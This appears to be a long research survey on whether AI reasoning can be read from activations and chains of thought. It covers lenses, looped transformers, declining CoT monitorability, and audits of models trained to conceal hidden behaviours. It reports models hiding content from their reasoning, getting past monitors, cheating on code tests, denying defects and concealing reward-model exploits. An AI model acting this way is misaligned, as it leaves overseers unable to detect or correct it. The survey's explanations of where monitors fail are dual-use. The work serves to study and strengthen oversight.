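### Must anything the answer uses be recoverable?

There is a simple argument that a model cannot perfectly hide a value that affects its answer. Let a be everything stored at the filler positions, and let F be the rest of the model, which takes a and the other text and produces the answer. If replacing one hidden value with another changes the answer, then a must differ between the two cases, and F must respond to the difference. So at least one function of the activations, F, recovers whatever the answer depends on, and an auditor with the weights can run it.

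This argument holds whether the content is faint, scattered, in the attention patterns or impossible to name. It shows that a model cannot rely on information that is absent from its activations, but it does not guarantee that an auditor can recover the intermediate steps. For tungsten plus carbon, F returns 80, which the auditor can already see in the output. The auditor wants the 74, and running F does not help the auditor find a simpler function that would return it. Such a function may not exist, because a model that had memorised the answer for this pair of elements would have no 74 to find.

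A trained probe could find the function for atomic numbers because the periodic table provides labels to train on, but an unknown plan has no such labels. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, suggests that labels matter a lot. In its test of finding where a model stores a given intermediate variable, the best performer was DAS, a supervised method that learns which directions to swap to change that variable. The features of sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, did no better than raw neurons.

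The auditor also has to decide how complex the probe should be. A linear probe would miss a fact split between two dots. A large neural network might recover the fact, but it might also compute something the model never did. Given a faint trace of the word "tungsten" at some dot, it could learn from its labels that tungsten goes with 74, and then output 74 even though the model had not computed it. The auditor can test for this by changing what the probe found and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

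Activations can also hold information that the model fails to use. Biran and colleagues, whose work Brauer and colleagues summarise, studied questions that require one fact to look up another. They copied vectors from late layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to process them, and this corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong. The model seems to have retrieved the first fact too late to use it in looking up the second.

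### Lenses fitted to the model

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call it "often brittle" and add a learned correction at each layer:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(A · h + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until p is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This needs only unlabelled text, and it could undo a fixed rotation of the activations. But it works poorly on filler, because the final prediction at a dot is usually another dot, so the training favours a correction that produces "." and discards the 74. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output, and considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for this purpose.

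The Jacobian lens uses a matrix J that measures cause and effect instead. Each entry of J is the amount by which a small change to one entry of the middle-layer vector changes one entry of a final-layer vector, averaged over the current and later positions and over about a thousand prompts. The reading is then

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(J · h))

and the logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

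In the toy model, suppose that the later layers on average add half of the third entry to the first. Then J turns (0.5, 0.1, 4) into (2.5, 0.1, 4). Without Norm, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 91%. If the third entry is −4, the vector becomes (−1.5, 0.1, −4), and the third token is the most likely, at 75%. The Jacobian lens can therefore detect the sign of the third entry, which the logit lens missed. But if the later layers add half of the third entry in some contexts and subtract it in others, the average effect is zero and the Jacobian lens misses it too. The Jacobian lens might also miss a direction that a model used only when computing over dots, because dots after a question make up very little of ordinary text and would barely affect the average.

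Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 with 100 prompts of Wikipedia text. They compared it with the logit lens on the 244 two-fact sums the model got right. The table gives the share of questions for which each value was the top number, at the layer and position where it was clearest.

| Hidden value | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 78.7% | 77.5% |
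| Second atomic number | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 88.5% | 88.1% |

Both lenses gave their best reading at the same layer and position in all three rows. If the dots had held a clearer version of these numbers in an earlier layer, in a form that only the Jacobian lens could translate, that lens should have given its best reading there. So the logit lens does not seem to have limited the readings for these sums. However, all three peaks are at layer 50 or above, and the two lenses tend to converge towards the top of a model, so the result is little evidence about a model that had learned to keep its results elsewhere.

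Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It revealed intermediate values more reliably than the original. But it is still a single linear map at each layer, so it could not recover a fact split into a product.

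A fitted lens does not always improve on the logit lens. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at the first nine layers and in single digits only at the last, where the logit lens was nearly perfect. GPT-2 is a small, old model and the test used at most 150 text sequences, so this result is weak evidence about DeepSeek V3. The text used to fit a lens also affects its readings. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese give readings in different languages for the same hidden state. The concept was mostly stable, however, because when the paper's method broke the output matrix itself into features, without using any text, the same feature was dominant under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts.

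### Methods that answer in sentences

A patchscope copies a hidden vector into a separate prompt designed to bring out its meaning. For example, an auditor could take the vector from the fourth dot, put it in place of the "x" in "x means", and let the model continue the sentence. This needs no labels or training, and the reply can be several words long. The model's own later layers do the decoding, so a patchscope may recover information even from directions that have little effect through the output matrix. The risk is that the model can't interpret a vector outside its usual context and writes something plausible anyway.

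A natural language autoencoder has two trained parts. A verbalizer describes an activation vector in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description. A description is good if it preserves enough information to rebuild the vector. This method also requires no labels, but it requires training two models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and calls it "surprisingly workable", especially for simple concepts. The method may miss a faint trace, because the trace adds so little to the vector that leaving it out of the description hardly affects the reconstruction.

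| Method | What it needs | Faint directions | Thin spreading | Attention patterns | No single word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Ordinary text | Partly, but biased towards the output | If positions are averaged first | No | No |
| Jacobian lens | Ordinary text and gradients | If later layers usually carry them to the output | If positions are averaged first | No | Only through related words |
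| Patchscope | A suitable prompt | If later layers can read them | If positions are averaged first | No | Yes |
| Trained probe | Labels | Yes | If fitted to pooled positions | If fitted to attention weights | If someone can label it |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further trained models | If they matter to the reconstruction | If positions are averaged first | No | Yes |

These entries follow from how each method works, not from trials on models trained to conceal. In such trials, Anthropic found that tools of this kind help mainly with easier targets. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether patchscopes, probes or natural language autoencoders would extend their results to harder cases.

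Only the trained probe could address all four blind spots, but it is also the only method that requires the auditor to know what to look for, so it makes sense to use the other methods to form guesses first. If a patchscope on the averaged dots produced something about heavy metals, the auditor could label a batch of questions by element, fit a probe, and then run a transplant to see whether the answer depends on what the probe found.

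## Do changes in training and architecture make reasoning harder to monitor?

Tests by OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the written reasoning of leading models became a less complete guide to their behaviour during 2026. Few of these tests looked at whether the models' activations also became harder to read. A model that stops writing that tungsten's atomic number is 74 may still represent the number in its residual stream in a form researchers can read.

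Assessments of chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring worsened quickly. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* rated most leading models as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Nine months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### Two ways for reasoning to leave the text

A model's chain of thought (CoT) can become less informative because the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, or because it has learned to choose what to leave out. OpenAI researchers measured a proxy for each in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), published in November. For the first, they measured how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning (no-CoT ability), and for the second, how well it can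 follow instructions about what its CoT contains (controllability).

They found that no-CoT ability rises as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes in architecture raise it too. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining on ordinary text but has had no further training. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

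where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gave all three 50%, the perplexity is 2.

Better prediction would plausibly bring more unwritten reasoning, because much text states a result without the working. For example, a model can only predict "80" after "the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to" if it does the sum in a single pass. But the link could also have other causes, since models with lower perplexity are usually larger and trained on more data, either of which might help them reason without writing.

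The cause of the correlation matters less for forecasting, because no-CoT ability will probably keep rising if companies keep lowering perplexity. The pseudonymous blogger draganover (2026) collected evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the correlation is strong, and called on all the leading companies to publish it for their own models. OpenAI has published the correlation, and Anthropic has published its perplexity scores.

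Controllability depends more on what happens after pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase it.

Wang and colleagues call no-CoT ability and controllability "imperfect proxies", and there are several reasons to agree. No-CoT ability shows which steps a model could leave out, but models often write down steps they don't need. Controllability tests usually ask the model openly to change its CoT, which is different from the model deciding to conceal something. A model could do badly on both tests and still write a misleading CoT, for example by justifying an answer it reached some other way. Neither measure uses the model's activations. Even so, Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

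### What the AI Security Institute measured

In May 2026, AISI, which tests leading models before their release, predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless developers intervened. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

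The largest change was in no-CoT ability. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need for it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model computes.

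Some of this jump may not come from reasoning. When AISI made an earlier estimate for Astra's system card, it warned that it had had little time for testing and that the figure might be too high because the model could have seen the problems in training. The December figure may be too high for the same reason. Contamination would have to be severe to explain most of a nearly sevenfold increase, but it can affect one model much more than the others.

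AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their CoT. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the CoT ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to do this, and gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. In a simulated test, recent models were also more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

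AISI still considers monitoring useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model review both the actions and the written reasoning of another, so losing one source of evidence does not make the whole system useless. But AISI saw no sign that the trend toward harder-to-monitor systems would reverse by itself.

### Control over the written reasoning

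Earlier in the year, the evidence on controllability was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the CoT. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words related to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of CoTs that followed the instruction.

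The 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, and often remarked in their CoT that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model.

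Astra, by contrast, complied 60.9% of the time when its CoTs were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, according to its system card. At the same length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%. Length alone can't explain the rise, since the comparison holds it roughly constant.

This seems to conflict with the March finding that reinforcement learning reduces control, but the training may have been different. Rewarding correct mathematics doesn't encourage a model to follow instructions about its style of reasoning. Developers also reward leading models for following instructions in general, and that habit could spread to their CoT. This is a guess, but it would explain why Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control.

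The system card does report a limit on what Astra can hide. OpenAI gave it a mathematical side task that was too hard to do without writing, and a monitor that saw both the CoT and the actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise the reasoning it depends on as ordinary text about something else. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to spot than most things, so the test supports this conclusion only for fairly conspicuous reasoning. The limit also weakens as no-CoT ability grows, because fewer tasks then require a model to write anything.

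### When a penalty reaches the CoT

Training can also change written reasoning directly if the reward depends on the CoT itself. For example, a developer might penalise a model for taking shortcuts, whether they appear in its CoT or in its actions.

A model can reduce this kind of penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. If the grader reads the CoT, both changes reduce the penalty equally, but the second may be easier to learn because the model can keep earning rewards the same way. OpenAI has committed not to put this kind of direct pressure on the CoTs of its leading models.

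OpenAI has nevertheless broken this rule by accident, grading the CoTs of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts the argument. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

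The damage presumably depends on how often the graded CoT contains the unwanted behaviour and how large the penalty is. OpenAI's result suggests that some grading doesn't necessarily ruin a model's written reasoning, but it doesn't show that heavier or more targeted grading would be harmless.

The text alone also can't show what such training does to the middle layers, because two different outcomes could produce the same text. A model that has learned not to mention a shortcut could still represent it clearly and suppress the words only in the last few layers, much as Bharadwaj's small model appeared to overwrite its intermediate numbers with dots. Or it could have stopped representing the shortcut in any form that resembles those words.

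### Looped transformers

Besides training a model to use its layers differently, developers can let it apply more layers before it has to write a token. A looped transformer does this by sending the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, which researchers also call recurrent depth.

*LoopCD* (2026) describes the usual design in three parts. The text first passes through p ordinary layers, then through a block of k layers that the model repeats d times, and finally through l more ordinary layers that lead to the output. The model has to store only the weights of each layer once, but it computes with many more:

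stored layers = p + k + l

computed layers = p + k·d + l

Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters, has 2 layers before its loop, 4 inside it and 2 after it. It stores these 8 layers, but with 32 loops it computes 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model trained to reason in writing, has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, so it computes 192.

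Running a model's layers four times makes its longest chain of calculation steps about four times as long, so the model could do more of the divisions in Euclid's method before writing anything. Filler tokens let a model do more steps in parallel but barely lengthen the chain.

Looping could in principle replace much of the written chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which each written token summarises L consecutive steps of a computation, and the steps in between exist only in the looped vectors. If L is 10, a calculation that needed 1,000 written steps now needs 100, and the reader sees only every tenth state.

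Learning to do this may be hard, for a reason that also held back filler tokens in the 3SUM experiments. Next-token prediction gives a model no direct feedback on the nine hidden steps, so the model has to learn them from whether the tenth is right. The same paper suggests that developers might supervise selected states along the way, and warns that ordinary pretraining may not be enough for a model to learn the computation at all. The extra capacity is certain, but experiments are needed to find out how much of it a trained model will use.

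### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher whose filler experiments appear above, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts the exchange that followed. Neuralese is reasoning that a model carries out in its own vectors instead of in a human language.

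Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about CoT monitoring and that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him to the same statement. A week later, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour. Outsiders therefore have press reports that Astra repeats layers, but they don't know which layers or how many times.

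Looping could increase a model's depth by much more than a factor of two. If GPT-4 could do ten dependent steps without writing, a model twice as deep might do about twenty, and it would still need the CoT for a problem that took hundreds. Pachocki's figure is therefore good evidence that Astra does not do most of its long reasoning in loops. It is less reassuring about later models, because nothing in the design stops them from using more loops.

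The real disagreement seems to be about whether companies should trade any monitorability for performance. Some safety researchers think none should, since a small first step makes a larger second one easier for everybody. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called for published measurements. A European Union code of practice now calls for those measurements to be reported to the EU's AI Office.

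OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Axios described it in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) as a better model that is also harder to monitor. The system card supports that description. OpenAI compared three monitors: one given only the chain of thought (CoT), one given only the model's actions, and one given both. Astra's CoT contained less evidence of misbehaviour than the CoTs of earlier models, partly because Astra writes less. On some tests, though, Astra was about as monitorable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor given both, which OpenAI uses in practice, remained more reliable than the one given only the CoT.

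The system card says that if future models show similar declines, OpenAI will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. Asking Astra to be more open doesn't seem to help, since OpenAI's prompts could make it less monitorable but not more monitorable.

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra's greater ability, not to its architecture or to any direct pressure on its CoT. That may be right, but it's hard for outsiders to check because Astra differs from its predecessors in training, size and apparently architecture, and Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. The best test would compare two models trained the same way, one with repeated layers and one without.

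### A lens between the loops

If a model does more computation between words by looping through its layers, an auditor would like to read its state after each loop. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They gave it 2,000 small arithmetic problems, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer immediately. With 16 loops, the model's vector passes through 68 layers, and they read the vector after each layer at the position that produces the answer.

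They used two methods. One was the ordinary logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first runs the vector through Huginn's last two layers, the ones that normally prepare the final state for output:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(C(Norm(h))))

where C stands for those two layers. (The formula writes the readout in the same way as the earlier ones.)

In an ordinary transformer, the readings usually settle gradually as the vector moves up through the layers. In Huginn, they swung back and forth in every loop. The logit lens mostly showed numbers after the first three layers of the loop, as it should for arithmetic, but almost none after the fourth. In one example, the top tokens after the fourth layer included "unity", "friendships" and "impulse". When the researchers applied the coda lens to the same vector, they got "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2".

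The reverse happened after the first layer of the loop, where the logit lens still gave a high proportion of numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output feeds both the next loop and the final layers, which may force it into another format.

Huginn's training did not reward hiding its reasoning, but an auditor who ran only a logit lens on the fourth layer could have concluded that the reasoning was illegible. The numbers were still there and could be read after a short, known transformation, as in the rotated toy model.

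In the second part of the study, Lu and colleagues looked for steps in sequence. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should first represent 6 and then 7. They took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose results were single digits, and tracked how highly each number ranked after each loop. They used the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth, the layers where each lens worked best. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result from early on. On most problems, the intermediate result briefly ranked higher at around the sixth loop. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the researchers did not reach a conclusion.

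They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, most likely because Huginn was doing very little of it. It answered only 19% of the original arithmetic problems correctly. On the GSM8K word problems, its accuracy without a CoT rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped rising. With a written CoT it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also found that Huginn reasons poorly and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it left Huginn out of the main experiments.

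Lu and colleagues acknowledge that both lenses could have missed subtler or more distributed reasoning. They also did not replace any vectors to see which ones the answer depended on. A stronger test would use a looped model that clearly improves with more loops, because otherwise the auditor doesn't know whether there is any reasoning to find.

### Training that makes the CoT more informative

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method, can instead make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. The method rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines cases in which models' CoTs became easier to monitor even though monitorability wasn't a training goal. It treats monitorability and reasoning ability as separate, so improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

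Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to produce the improvement deliberately. They wanted the CoT to carry as much information as possible about the output that follows it. For each question x, the model produces several CoTs, each followed by an output. The reward for CoT z with output o is

r = (log p(o | x, z) − log of the average of p(o | x, z′)) / length of o

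where the average runs over all the CoTs z′ that the model wrote for that question. Suppose the model writes four CoTs about a sum and one of them leads to "80". If "80" has a probability of 90% after that CoT and 10% after each of the other three, the average is 30% and the reward for a one-token output is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If "80" is equally likely after all four, the CoT has told an observer nothing about the answer, and the reward is zero.

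The training concentrates on the least informative CoTs. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. This discourages it from inventing a private code. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tested it on three model organisms, which are models that researchers had deliberately trained to have less informative CoTs.

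| What the model had learned | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reason more briefly | Monitorability score on science questions, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| To pass visible code tests without solving the problem | Cheating that a CoT monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| To deny defects in a product | Denials that a CoT monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model had scored 3.79 before it learned to be brief, so the training recovered a little over half of a small loss, while keeping about 80% of the reduction in length. In the other two cases, the training changed the models' behaviour as well as their CoTs, and much of the benefit came from the models misbehaving less. For instance, denials fell from 55.6% of the relevant conversations to 24.5%. The coding result is weaker than the other two because the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

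Longer CoTs do not account for most of this. When the researchers simply rewarded the coding model for writing more, its CoTs were about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

They also measured whether the CoT influences the answer. They cut each CoT off at successive points, let the model continue, and looked for passages that changed the probability of its original answer by more than ten percentage points. On a set of hard science questions, only 42% of CoTs from the ordinary version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had such a passage. The share was 37% in the version trained for brevity, and the new training raised it to 41 or 42%, an increase well within the margin of error. In the other CoTs, the influence may have been spread over many small steps, or the model may have largely settled on its answer without relying on the CoT.

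This points to a limit on what the method can do about hidden reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, it will give the same answer whatever it writes, so the reward is close to zero for every CoT and training has almost nothing to reinforce. A row of dots also gets no reward, because it is the same each time. The method might discourage a model from using dots where an informative CoT is possible, but it can't make a model show working that its answer doesn't depend on. Anwar and colleagues say it has yet to be shown how well the gains last as models get better at answering without a CoT. They also note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can hold information back when told to, which suggests that a model's tendencies deserve as much attention as its abilities.

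### What follows for activations

Anwar and colleagues did look at activations in one experiment. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests and tested whether an observer that saw only the beginning of a CoT could predict whether the response would be safe. One observer was a language model that read the text, and the other was a linear probe on the residual stream at that text's last token. The table gives each observer's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses so that guessing would score 50%.

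| Set of requests | Text monitor, before → after | Activation probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Training aimed at the text also made the activations more informative, by three to nine points. The simplest explanation is that the activations at a given token partly encode the text before it. If the CoT states more clearly what the model is about to do, a probe can pick that up without reading any unwritten reasoning. The probe also scored higher than the language model, but the comparison is unfair because only the probe had labelled examples to learn from. The experiment does show that the two kinds of monitorability can improve together.

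There is no comparable measurement for the changes that made written reasoning less informative. These changes clearly increase the amount of reasoning that an auditor could find only in the activations, but they do not imply that the activations have become harder to read. The available evidence is mildly encouraging, since reinforcement learning taught Kimi K2.5 to reason in writing without making its hidden atomic numbers any harder to read. Controlling a CoT may even leave a trace in the activations, because a model probably has to represent a word somewhere to avoid it reliably.

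Harder problems are a bigger concern. Researchers have tested the decoding methods mostly on sums of two facts and systems of a few equations, and even there some intermediate values seldom reached the top of the list. A competition problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes probably involves many more steps, including ideas such as "this case is symmetrical to the last one" that have no single token. A model that solves it in one pass must fit these steps into a limited number of layers. Its activations could become harder to interpret because they reflect more steps, even if training never rewarded concealment.

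Looping would make auditing harder in practice because an auditor would have to check a lens separately at each layer of the loop, as the Huginn readings show. But the same weights must process the vector at the start of every loop, which may keep its format fairly stable across loops. If so, a probe or fitted lens that works after the third loop might also work after the tenth.

Auditors can test most of these ideas, but only on models whose weights they have. Outside researchers can examine Huginn and Ouro, but they depend on the companies for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI lists activation-based monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating.

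## How well do interpretability auditors work on models trained to conceal?

Auditors have uncovered hidden behaviours in models trained to keep quiet about them, but their success varies widely with the training method. Three kinds of model give them progressively harder tests:

- Cooperative models have had no training to conceal anything. The models whose filler tokens Brauer and colleagues decoded belong here.
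- Secretive models have learned not to admit a behaviour or reveal a fact when someone asks. Their training targets what they write, not what their activations look like.
- Models trained against an auditor have had that auditor's score as part of their training, which therefore favours whatever makes them harder to read.

Some activation monitors lose accuracy when developers train a model against them, while other designs stay more accurate. The audits described below used cooperative or secretive models, so they are only indirect evidence about a model trained to make its reasoning harder to read from its activations.

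### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 secretive models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour. They instilled the behaviour with either 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to admit the behaviour. After this training, the models confessed much less often but still showed the behaviours.

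An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Several tools only change how the agent gets text out of the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues a passage outside the usual chat format. Each also had a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. Another tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program.

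The five tools that used activations were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders (which split an activation into learned features), activation oracles (which answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering (which add a vector to the activations to change what the model writes). The table gives overall success rates for the text tools and for one kind of steering.

| Tool | Hidden behaviour found |
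|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Among the activation tools, oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

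The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. The next table shows how many percentage points the five activation tools added, on average, to the success rate of chat alone.

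| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From demonstrations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Training a model on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour teaches it words for that behaviour, and the tools may be picking up those words. They may find no such description in a model trained only on demonstrations. Similarly, in work on filler tokens, the models whose hidden steps researchers have decoded had usually learned to write out similar steps.

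Agents often failed to use good evidence, so the negative numbers do not prove that the stronger training made the activations harder to read. On a model that cheated at programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they didn't have, which led the agents to follow false leads.

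The activations for the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles came from 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws may not have been active on any of them. Even so, these tools sometimes helped a great deal. Agents detected one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the activation tools helped, while scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

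Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models come from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave readable traces. Behaviours that emerge gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### Auditors that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The auditor writes a question next to some placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each vector v to the oracle's own vector h at that placeholder, scaled to the same length:

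h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10). The software scales v to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h, so h′ is (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its original length. For the tungsten question, an auditor could insert the vectors from ten dots and ask which chemical elements they represent.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about instructions in a model's prompt, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. None of these activations came from a model that was concealing information.

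Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on secretive models. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Another model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% on it, compared with 52% for an earlier method. Both earlier methods were built on the logit lens, so an auditor using an oracle can recover some secrets that the logit lens misses.

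The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the fraction of variance explained to score how well the reconstructor rebuilt the vector from the description:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

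The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means reconstructing activations perfectly.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using an autoencoder to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. To succeed, an AI agent had to find the motive that linked dozens of odd habits. The paper reports that agents found it in 12–15% of audits with the autoencoder, without seeing the training data, and in under 3% with other tools.

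That is a real improvement, but most audits still failed. The model had also learned about the flaws from synthetic documents, which AuditBench suggests makes a model easier to audit. The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned only individual habits.

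### Reading or guessing?

An auditor that answers in words could answer correctly without reading anything the model computed. Like the judge in the filler experiments, an oracle that found a trace of "tungsten" at a dot could supply the atomic number, 74, from its own knowledge.

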